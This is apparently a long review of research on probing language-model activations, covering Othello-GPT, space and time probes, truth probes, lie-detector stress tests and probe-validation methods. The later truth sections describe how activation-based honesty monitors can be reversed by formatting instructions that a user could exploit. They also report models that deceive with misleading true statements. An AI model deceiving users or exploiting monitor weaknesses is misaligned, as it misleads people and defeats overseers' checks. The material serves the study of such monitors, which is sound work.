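They also trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a copy with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. Rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98, whereas random directions reached only 0.68 when fitted the same way. So the arrangement of the directions relative to one another does not depend on the names of the squares.

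In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) asks how far a probe's score exceeds the score available from simple facts about the input, which he calls the floor. He calls the best score available from the whole input the ceiling. A score no higher than the floor does not by itself show that the activations hold anything beyond those simple facts. This seems to be the case for the linear probe for black and white, which scores 75 per cent, while knowing which squares are empty and guessing the colours of the others gives about 76 per cent. Garg re-examined four well-known probing results, on places, Othello positions, the truth of statements and the personal characteristics of a model's users, using a floor computed from the input text alone. Some held up, but the text itself largely explained others.

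Researchers still use Othello-GPT as a test case. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a paper on detecting rule violations, takes the model's activations after layer 5 because accuracy is high there. It uses both linear probes and sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find directions that match concepts one to one, without using labels.

### Coordinates or countries?

The example with three countries is a simplified version of an objection to a well-known result about language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, R² on places held out from training was 0.911 worldwide, 0.864 in the United States and 0.359 in New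 York City. Non-linear probes did hardly any better, reaching 0.926 worldwide.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out that if the model has a separate feature for membership of each country, a probe can add those features up, weighting each by the country's latitude or longitude. The probe, rather than the model, would then contain the geometry of the world. The three imaginary country features score about the same as Llama-2 did, so a score of 0.911 is compatible with a model that represents no coordinates. The close match is a coincidence, since real countries vary in size and the published figure averages latitude and longitude.

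Some of the names also revealed roughly where the place was. About a quarter of the entries in the world dataset included a state or province. The researchers moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that they would not take the activations at the state's name. But the model had already processed "Iowa" by then, and a feature for Iowa would have been enough to locate the county fairly well.

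We can measure this using Garg's floor, which in the three-country example is the R² of 0.914 obtained from the country alone. If a place's name is enough to determine its latitude, the ceiling is 1, which leaves a gap of 0.086. A probe that scored 0.96 would cover about 53 per cent of that gap ((0.96 − 0.914)/0.086 ≈ 0.53). Although 0.96 looks close to 0.914, that would be respectable evidence of something finer than countries.

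*More than Correlation* (2023) reports probes for latitude and longitude on two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. For major cities in the United States, Britain, China and Japan, the predictions from DeBERTa-v2 fell in roughly the right parts of the map and formed clearly separate groups. The paper suggests that this could be even more conclusive evidence of a spatial model, but a probe using only four country features would also put the cities in four separate groups, each in the right part of the map. Evidence against that explanation has to come from how places are arranged within a country, or from countries the probe was not trained on.

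### Leaving out a country

Gurnee and Tegmark left one country out of the probe's training data and then tested whether the probe could locate places in that country.

In the three-country example, this would fail badly. Suppose we train the probe only on the countries at 40 and 20 degrees. Training keeps the weights of this kind of probe as small as possible, so it will learn an offset of 30 and weights of +10 and −10. The feature for the northern country was never active in training, so its weight stays at 0, and the probe will predict 30 degrees for every place in that country, whose mean latitude is 60. Whichever country we leave out, the probe predicts the average of the other two.

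To score the real probes, Gurnee and Tegmark used what they call proximity error. For a given place, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. Zero is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5. They did the same for dates, by training probes on when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when the *New York Times* published its headlines. For the largest model, the average errors were:

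| Dataset | What they left out | Error when included | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | a country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | a state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | a borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | a century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | a decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | a year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for the world more than doubled but was still far below 0.5. For New York, it was close to what guessing would give. The maps are more informative than the averages because they compare the predictions with the average position of the training data. Most countries were placed in roughly the right direction from that position but at the wrong distance.

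This rules out a model with one unrelated feature for each country and nothing else. Gurnee and Tegmark called it "weak evidence" that the probe was extracting features the model had learned, but memorising how to convert the model's coordinates into human ones. They acknowledged that it did not rule out a hierarchy of place features that cross national borders.

Such a hierarchy would give the same result. Suppose the model doesn't represent latitude, but has a feature for Nordic places and one for each Nordic country, and we train the probe without Norway. From Sweden and Finland, the probe learns to move its prediction north whenever the Nordic feature is active. It therefore moves Norwegian towns north, but not far enough, because part of the adjustment for Sweden and Finland is in the weights on their own features, and the feature for Norway has no weight.

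They also left out whole types of place, such as all natural landmarks, in case the model had one set of coordinates for cities and another for lakes. For the largest model, the error on the world dataset rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. So the probe mostly reads something that different types of place share. Features for countries and regions would also be shared in this way.

### Single neurons

The language model is trained without labels, so a neuron whose activity varies with latitude would be better evidence than a probe. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some whose activity varied with the true location of cities, landmarks and other places. They regard this as very strong evidence that the model learned and uses spatial features.

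That seems a little too confident, because a neuron that was active only for Europe would also correlate with longitude. Gurnee and Tegmark tested two of the neurons by setting each to zero in a smaller Llama-2 model and listing the ten passages where this most harmed next-word prediction. For one neuron, the next word was "Europe" in five of the ten passages, including one about Mount Etna, and "Western" or "Southern" in two more. These results fit a neuron that represents being in Europe at least as well as one that represents a coordinate. For the other neuron, all ten passages were about climate, mostly in the tropics, which could reflect latitude or just a type of weather.

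The evidence is better for time than for space. Leaving out a century or a decade hardly affected the probes, although this may partly be because every period except the first and last has neighbours on both sides. Gurnee and Tegmark also fixed a single neuron at a range of values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film and book appeared, and the predicted decade changed with the value. A feature for a single decade could make that decade more or less likely, but we wouldn't expect it to move the prediction through several decades. This test covered only one neuron and three sentences, but the spatial case has no similar result.

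Their own conjecture about space is a compromise between coordinates and countries. They suggest that the model has reference points at several scales, perhaps continents, countries and cities, and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. They believe the model uses this "hierarchical mesh" to represent absolute position, in the same way that a linear probe would, but they say they have not shown this.

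If they are right, the choice between coordinates and place membership is partly a matter of degree. It is still unsettled whether the model combines the reference points itself. In the three-country example, the country features are independent, so the activations for the northern country are as different from those for the middle country as from those for the southern one, and nothing in the network orders the countries from north to south. For a mesh to represent position, later layers would have to treat neighbouring places as neighbours, for instance when the model estimates the distance between two towns on opposite sides of a border.

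## Do truth probes read truth or something that goes with it?

A probe for latitude might only be adding up features for countries. A probe for truth has many more shortcuts available, because true sentences usually differ from false ones in other ways. Their words tend to be more probable, more people believe them, and textbooks are more likely to contain them. A probe that picked up any of these differences could separate true sentences from false ones very well even if the network had no feature for truth.

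This matters because a language model sometimes outputs a falsehood about something it answers correctly when prompted differently. A probe that read truth from the model's activations could catch these cases.

### Training on true and false statements

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements they can confidently label, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). They give the model one statement at a time and record its activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last word or the full stop. In these models, the activations at each word can depend only on that word and the ones before it, so in "The earth is round" they can't depend on the whole statement until "round".

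In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small non-linear network as a truth probe, using 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventions. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and always trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. A probe can't pass this test just by learning features specific to the training topics, but it could still pass by learning a correlate of truth that all six topics share.

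Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B, a larger model, and added a seventh set of statements, about capital cities. On topics left out of the probes' training, accuracy ranged from 69.4 per cent for elements to 97.3 per cent for capitals. The sets on capitals and cities overlap a good deal, which inflates the accuracy on both. On the other five, no probe did better than 83.1 per cent.

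They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The training statements had been almost entirely affirmative. These are the percentages correct at three late layers:

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 55.5 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 76.6 | 46.0 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |

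About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give roughly 50 per cent. Five of the six scores are below that. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on data that also included negated statements on the other topic and affirmative versions of every test statement. The new probes scored only 52.6 to 62.9 per cent. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned something that goes with truth in the training statements but not in even slightly different ones.

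### Three candidates

Levinstein and Herrmann list about a dozen properties that a probe could mistake for truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and socially acceptable to assert. They doubt that better data could exclude them all, because researchers can only train on statements whose truth they can label. Labels are often disputed when the truth differs from common belief or from what people can check. For example, Azaria and Mitchell label the statement that humans have five senses as true, although it is doubtful. A probe that tracked common belief would be scored as correct on this statement.

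Three of the candidates make different predictions about unusual claims. The table shows how a probe that read each of them would classify a negated truth, a truth that few people know and a popular myth:

| What the probe reads | "Paris is not in Japan" | "Scandium has the atomic number 21" | "People use only ten per cent of their brains" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | true | true | false |
| How probable the words are | false | unsure | true |
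| Whether people commonly believe it | true | unsure | true |
| Whether it is true and contains no negation | false | true | false |

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that after the words "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama-2 model assigns France a higher probability than any other country. The false ending is therefore more probable than any true one.

A probe for "true and contains no negation" would call every negated statement false, so it would be right about half the time. A probe for common belief should do well, since nearly everyone who thinks that the earth orbits the sun also rejects the negation. Only a probe for how probable the words are should score well under 50 per cent, because probability tends to reverse the right answers. The result for negated facts, 37.3 per cent at two layers, fits this best. The scores for negated companies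 are close enough to 50 to fit the "no negation" candidate too, so the probes may have relied on different correlates for different topics.

A probe can also latch on to negation by itself. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to find truth without labels, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs that consist of a statement and its negation. If the probe outputs p⁺ for the statement and p⁻ for the negation, training minimises

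(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term makes the two outputs add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. But a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative statement and 0 for every negated one also brings both terms to zero, while being right only half the time. Levinstein and Herrmann got almost exactly this probe when they tried the method on LLaMA 30B. At layer 56, its average output was 0.990 for affirmative statements and 0.012 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 56.8 per cent. Burns and colleagues had foreseen the problem and rescaled the activations to hide which statements were negated, but the same rescaling didn't prevent it in Levinstein and Herrmann's test.

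### Truth against probability

Marks and Tegmark replied by using simpler statements and directly testing whether probes read probability instead of truth. They measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama-2 gives its words. It was 0.85 for statements that a city is in some country and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negations of those statements. A probe trained on both the statements and their negations therefore can't get the labels right by reading probability.

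These mixed probes did generalise better. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved their performance on negated translations. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no factual claim and ended in either the most probable next word or the hundredth most probable. These probes did well on translations, but worse than chance on some of the sets where probability and truth diverge. So the activations contain something that goes with truth and is not just the plausibility of the text.

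Whether truth probes detect truth or something that goes with it seems to depend on the size of the model and on the layer. In the Llama-2 model with 13 billion weights, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separate along the opposite one. In the model with 70 billion weights, both kinds of statement separate along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models, and perhaps earlier layers, represent something less general than truth, such as a close association between "Beijing" and "China".

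They also tested whether the model uses these directions. They gave it two statements with the correct verdicts, TRUE or FALSE, and then a third statement without one. While the model processed a false third statement, they added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of it, which ought to make the model treat it as true. Let D be the probability of answering TRUE minus the probability of answering FALSE. The score is

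(D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A score of 0 means that the change did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. They scored the opposite change in the same way. All the tests used Spanish translations:

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
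|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row uses the direction from the average activations of false statements to the average activations of true ones. The second uses the direction found by training a linear probe in the standard way. The two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but in the smaller model the first direction changed the answers far more. So accuracy alone doesn't identify the direction that most affects the model's answers.

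The third row shows why the first doesn't prove that there is a truth direction. A direction derived from probable and improbable text, rather than from facts, closed 70 per cent of the gap in one test. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and suggest it happened because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for translations. That is likely, but it also makes translations a poor choice for telling the two apart. The transfer to negated statements is better evidence than the intervention that the probes aren't reading probability. Marks and Tegmark also accept that, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, they can't separate truth from being commonly believed or verifiable.

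### Two directions instead of one

Even with negated statements in the training data, it was unclear whether the models had one direction for truth or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, give an account with two directions that also explains why the early probes failed. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activations as

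a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for statements of that topic. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in every case. The other direction, t_P, does so only when the statement is affirmative, and points the opposite way when it is negated.

In affirmative statements p is always 1, so true and false statements differ along t_G + t_P, and a probe trained only on these will find roughly that direction. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths g and q, the part of the probe's output that depends on truth is τ(g² + q²) for affirmative statements and τ(g² − q²) for negated ones. If g and q are equal, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If q is larger, it gets them backwards, as five of Levinstein and Herrmann's six probes did. This can happen even if the model has a general truth direction.

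The product τp is +1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. It is −1 for "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So t_P tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not", which is very close to what Marks and Tegmark meant by "association".

Truth is the product of τp (the association) and p (whether the statement is negated), just as a disc's colour in the Othello example is the product of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A linear probe can't compute either product from its two factors. Bürger and colleagues report scores in AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect and 0 is a complete reversal. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G scored 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. A linear probe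 could not have done this if the activations held only the association and the presence of a "not", so the network must have already combined the two.

The direction also carried over to other kinds of statement. Trained on affirmative and negated English statements, the classifier was 93.9 per cent accurate on new topics and only slightly less accurate on German translations than on the English originals. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models had a similar pair of directions. The classifier also separated lies from honest answers among 104 replies in role-played scenes, for instance from a seller who does or doesn't have a termite problem to hide. It was 93.8 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary linear probe. This last result is less convincing than it looks, because each scene had one version with an incentive to lie and one without, so a probe that responded to the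 incentive could also have scored well.

This account has two limits. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it failed on other topics. So some correlates of truth work only within a single topic, and a probe trained on one topic may well use them. They also did not test, by changing the activations, whether the model's output depends on t_G.

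### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made that test on Gemma-2-9B, and also asked which parts of the direction matter. To divide it into parts they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k,

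in which only a few of the weights f are above zero for any one input. Each direction d is a feature in the sense used here. The dictionary they used has 16,384 of them for one layer of the model. If w is the probe's direction, its output is approximately the sum of f_i (w · d_i), so w · d_i measures how much the probe would respond if feature i were active.

They ranked the features in two ways, by the size of w · d_i and by how much small changes in each feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 features on each list had only 22 in common (11 per cent), though that is about nine times as many as chance would give.

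Then they instructed the model to answer incorrectly and removed features while it judged factual statements. Removing 16 features that were high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. The probe's output, by contrast, changed by 24 per cent when they removed the probe-only features and by 5 per cent when they removed the shared ones. Much of what the probe responds to therefore has little effect on what the model does.

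The contrast was smaller in a stricter test, where features were chosen on half of the statements and removed on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent. The contrast also reflects only a failure of ranking features by direction. Removing 16 features chosen by both how active they were and how much weight the probe gave them changed 17.6 per cent of the answers, nearly as many as the 18.1 per cent changed by removing the whole of t_G.

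The shared features may carry truth, or they may only make the word "True" more likely. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features have a causal role, but the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so few answers could change in the other direction. The accuracy figures are more helpful. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, or about 58 fewer correct answers. For 90 changed answers to produce that loss, roughly 74 must have gone from right to wrong, so at least 70 of the 86 statements whose answers changed from "True" to "False" were true. If the features only made the word "True" more likely, removing them should have affected false statements as well, since the model had answered "True" to hundreds of those.

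This is reasonable evidence that a few features that help the probe also affect the model's answers, and that their effect depends on whether the statement is true. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, under an odd instruction that the model mostly didn't follow for true statements. It also doesn't rule out that the features track common belief rather than truth, since the statements are the same uncontroversial ones that Bürger and colleagues used.

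### Unfamiliar wording

A monitor would have to work on text that doesn't look like "The city of Bhopal is in India". In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements from four datasets by adding typos, stray punctuation or negations, translating them into French or Spanish, or inverting the word order as Yoda does in *Star Wars*. They then measured how improbable the new wording was under each of ten models.

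The probes separated true from false statements less well as the wording became less probable. For one Llama 3.1 model, every method scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements and declined steadily from there. The decline also appeared when the researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly in their usual form.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered text, so the decline doesn't come only from old probes that had relied on a correlate. When the wording is unusual, the activations contain less information that a probe can use to tell true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow. But typos can make a sentence harder to understand, and a model that fails to work out what a sentence claims can't represent whether the claim is true. The decline would then come from a failure to understand the sentence,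 not from how the model represents truth. A decline after a change of word order is harder to explain this way, because every word is still intact.

### Personas and instructions

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test, and it changes the situation instead of the wording. Lennart Bürger co-wrote the paper, which tests some of his own earlier work. The researchers told three models to play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from *1984*. They collected 8,916 answers, half from these characters and half from the ordinary assistant, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the assistant's default answer.

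A probe could pass this test by detecting the instruction to play a character, which came before every false answer and no true one. So the experiment also includes the assistant's true answers placed after the character's prompt, as if the character had given them. Three further tests each set truth against one possible correlate. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes wrong answers more probable. In the second, a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]", although only the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction.

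These are AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, with the probes described by what the researchers trained them on:

| Training examples | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against probability | Truth against a character's belief | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
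| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Chat replies plus instructed wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the first two rows, probes trained on affirmative and negated statements rank true answers above false ones almost perfectly, even when the false ones are more probable. This supports Marks, Tegmark and Bürger on one point, that these probes don't just read probability. But in the last column their rankings are almost completely reversed, and all but one of the other earlier probes also score below chance. The exception scores 0.956 there, but it gets two of the other tests backwards, scoring 0.196 on different prompts and 0.000 on a character's belief.

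Von Klinski and colleagues attribute this to compliance. Developers train models to be honest, so a false answer normally breaks a rule, and a probe for falsehood may partly detect rule-breaking. This is plausible for the probes whose training examples contain instructions. It is less clear for the probe in the first row, which was trained on bare statements with nothing to comply with. Perhaps that probe detects something broader, such as whether text is what the context requires, which would include true statements in one setting and square brackets in another.

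The last row is the researchers' own probe. They added training examples in which the prompt demands a wrong answer, so that neither probability nor compliance could predict the labels. Its perfect scores in the last three columns are therefore not very surprising, as they acknowledge. Its 0.976 on characters it wasn't trained on is more impressive, but doesn't show that it detects truth in general. They dropped every question that the default assistant answered wrongly, so in their data "true" always coincides with "what the assistant would normally answer". A probe that detected only the second would have scored just as well. Other correlates probably remain too. On Gemma 4, the probe that uses "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three special tests, but only 0.171 on characters under the same prompt.

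### What a monitor can promise

A monitor that reads a correlate of truth can have a known error rate on text like the text it was tested on. This may be enough for an assistant that answers plain factual questions under one fixed prompt, and the error rate can be measured without knowing what the probe reads. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to one prompt did nearly as well on characters under a shared prompt (0.901) as on characters under different prompts (0.906), which is useful even though something other than truth evidently contributes to the result.

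The monitor may not keep that error rate when the link between truth and the correlate changes, and its output may give no warning. That same probe scores 0.032 when the correct answer has the wrong brackets, which means it ranks nearly every correct answer below the wrong one. A user could cause such a reversal by accident with a formatting request, or on purpose if they knew what the monitor relied on. Testing on more topics would not have revealed this, because a correlate like compliance can match truth on all of them.

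A monitor of this kind may also miss errors that the model makes under every prompt. If the probe follows the assistant's default answer, it will classify a popular myth as true whenever the assistant repeats it.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three openly available models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, someone selling a house with termites can say that no buyer has ever complained about insects, which is true if nobody has bought the house before. A probe that read only truth would correctly label that statement true.

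## How can one test whether a feature carries the concept itself?

Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts in which the correct answer broke an instruction, and used them to show that truth probes respond to something besides truth. The same approach works for other concepts, and researchers have several more ways to test what a probe detects.

Suppose a probe detects a concept B, such as whether a restaurant review is favourable. The network may have a feature for B itself, or only one for a correlate A, such as exclamation marks. Or the probe may compute B from several features, as one probe computed latitude from features for countries. The probe could be accurate in all three cases, so a test is useful only if its result would differ between them.

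### Breaking the correlation

One test, as with the exclamation marks, is to train a new probe on data in which A is unrelated to B. The probe will find B if the network has a feature for B, but not if the network has only a feature for A. Composition is harder to test this way because B depends on its ingredients, and no real set of places makes latitude unrelated to country. Researchers can instead look for cases that the composition would get wrong, such as house spiders for a probe for pets, or towns at different latitudes in the same country.

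Another version keeps the probe and edits the text so that only A changes. Klein (2026) tried both in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. In one experiment, the probes detected whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service. The suspected intermediate, which Klein calls the nuisance, was whether the reviewer liked the food. Klein trained the probes on the activations of two language models, using reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90, 70 or 50 per cent of the time. Klein then used the probes to score pairs of reviews that were meant to differ only in the opinion of the food.

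A probe's accuracy at detecting a good opinion of the service doesn't show whether it also responds to the opinion of the food. Let T be 1 if the opinion of the service is good and 0 if it is bad, let N be the same for the food, and suppose a probe outputs T + 0.5N. Its output is 1 or 1.5 when the opinion of the service is good and 0 or 0.5 when it is bad, so it separates good opinions of the service from bad ones perfectly. But changing only the opinion of the food moves the output half as far as changing only the opinion of the service.

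Klein's probes behaved similarly. For one model, nine probes trained with 90 per cent agreement were statistically equivalent in how well they detected good service, but editing the opinion of the food shifted their outputs by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. Among equally accurate probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing the person's gender shifted the output by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap. Replacing neutral words with synonyms typically shifted the outputs by 1 to 6 per cent.

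Most of this sensitivity came from the probes' training data. People write "I" and "my" about equally often in positive and negative product reviews. When Klein trained probes on reviews selected so that first-person wording went with negative opinions 90 per cent of the time, adding or removing that wording typically shifted the output of a probe for negative opinions by 12 to 17 per cent of the gap. When the two went together 50 per cent of the time, the average shift was within 8 per cent in three of the four experiments, though it reached 28 per cent for some of the service probes.

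The results also suggest that the models represent more about the service than can be inferred from the reviewer's opinion of the food. When the opinions of the food and the service agreed in 70 per cent of reviews, the best probe for one model had an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.70 for a prediction based only on whether the reviewer liked the food.

Edits can mislead when they change more than the researcher intended. Rewriting "not good" as "bad" removes a negation but also makes the opinion stronger, so a probe that reads the opinion correctly may seem to respond to negation. Klein checked the edits with two language models, which both accepted only 41 per cent of the human-written edits to the opinion of the food. Two other models classified 12 to 22 per cent of a sample of the accepted negation edits as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as having produced broken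 text.

### Overlapping directions

A probe can respond to A even if A and B are unrelated in its training data. Suppose that the network has a feature for each, with directions u and v of length 1, so that its activations are

h = Bu + Av + noise,

where A and B are each 0 or 1. The overlap between the directions is u · v = cos θ, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same.

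A simple probe can use the direction from the average activations of inputs without B to the average activations of inputs with B. If A and B are unrelated, A contributes equally to both averages, so the probe's direction is u. Adding B to an input raises the probe's output by u · u = 1, and adding A raises it by u · v = cos θ. If this overlap is 0.8, changing A moves the output 80 per cent as far as changing B, even though B has its own feature.

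A correlation in the training data can have the same effect without any overlap. If A and B agree 90 per cent of the time, A averages 0.9 among inputs with B and 0.1 among the others. The probe's direction is then u + 0.8v, and editing A again moves the output 80 per cent as far as changing B does.

Klein simulated both cases with activations of 256 numbers. The correlation produced a sensitivity of about 0.75, close to the calculated 0.8. With unrelated data, the sensitivity to A rose by 0.83 to 0.87 as the overlap increased, while the AUROC for B changed by at most 0.03. Accuracy is therefore almost useless for detecting that two directions overlap. The directions for service and food in the restaurant reviews overlapped by 0.65 to 0.83, so the problem also arises in practice.

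A probe can avoid responding to A by using the direction u − (cos θ)v, which is at right angles to v. But at an overlap of 0.8, this reduces the signal from B, relative to the noise, to 60 per cent of what it was. Training will favour this direction only when the noise is low. This probably explains why probes trained in the standard way were so sensitive to A in Klein's noisy simulation but much less sensitive to food in the real reviews.

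So a probe that responds to an edit of A may still be reading a real feature for B. The edit test works well for showing that a probe's output is not a clean measure of B, but it doesn't show that the network has no better representation of B.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe might also succeed by memorising its labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" for the word "walk" without using information about the word's role in the sentence. The 2025 study uses a standard method to measure how much a probe can memorise.

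Hewitt and Liang introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, this probe has to learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

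A linear probe on activations from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, identified the real part of speech 97.2 per cent of the time and the random one 71.2 per cent of the time, for a selectivity of 26.0. A non-linear probe scored 97.3 per cent on the real task, but it also scored 92.8 per cent on the random task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The non-linear probe's success on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the activations.

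Control tasks are less helpful for ruling out a correlation. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. But a probe that predicts which words are nouns from how common they are couldn't learn random labels for thousands of words, because many words are equally common. It would be selective even if the network didn't represent nouns.

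The method can be better at detecting composition if researchers assign the false labels to the suspected ingredients. In the example with three countries, they could label every place in the northern country 20 degrees too far south and every place in the middle country 20 degrees too far north. A probe trained on the three country features would predict these false latitudes exactly as well as the real ones, so its success wouldn't be evidence that the network orders the countries correctly. However, if a network had both country features and coordinates, a probe could also use the country features to fit the false latitudes, so low selectivity doesn't rule out a feature for latitude.

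Researchers also dispute what accuracy on the random task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve the task by returning the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. If 5 per cent of the test words are new and the most common label covers 15 per cent of them, the table is right almost 96 per cent of the time without learning any weights.

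*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probe was applied to a network with random weights. The score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the activations must allow the probe to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang had seen something similar. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

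Researchers still use selectivity. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used it to follow 12 concepts through the training of two language models. The concepts include part of speech and how common each word is. Separate selectivity scores for these two can't show how much of a word's part of speech a probe reads from how common the word is.

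### Encoding probes

An encoding probe instead predicts the activations from the concepts. Researchers give it several candidate concepts at once, then leave one out and measure how much worse its predictions become. This shows what that concept contributes beyond the others.

The 1,000 restaurant reviews show how this test handles a correlation. Exclamation marks matched the verdict in 90 per cent of them, and the network recorded only the exclamation marks. The correlation between the marks and the verdict is 0.8, so an encoding probe given only the verdict would explain 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variance in the activations. A probe given both explains all of it. Its error stays at 0 if we leave out the verdict, but rises to 36 per cent if we leave out the exclamation marks. If the network had a feature for the verdict itself, leaving out the verdict would raise the error.

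In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used this method on BERT, a text model, and on several versions of the speech model wav2vec2. From the basic speech model, an ordinary probe could identify the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. But leaving the speech sounds out of the encoding probe increased its error more than leaving out the speaker did, which suggests that the activations are not mainly about the speaker.

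The difference was clearest in a version trained to identify speakers. In its upper layers, the encoding probe explained almost all of the variance when its inputs included the speaker's identity, and almost none when they didn't. Leaving out the speech sounds made hardly any difference, even though an ordinary probe could still identify them better than chance. The top layers of the version trained to transcribe speech still contained some decodable information about the speaker, but it explained very little of the variance.

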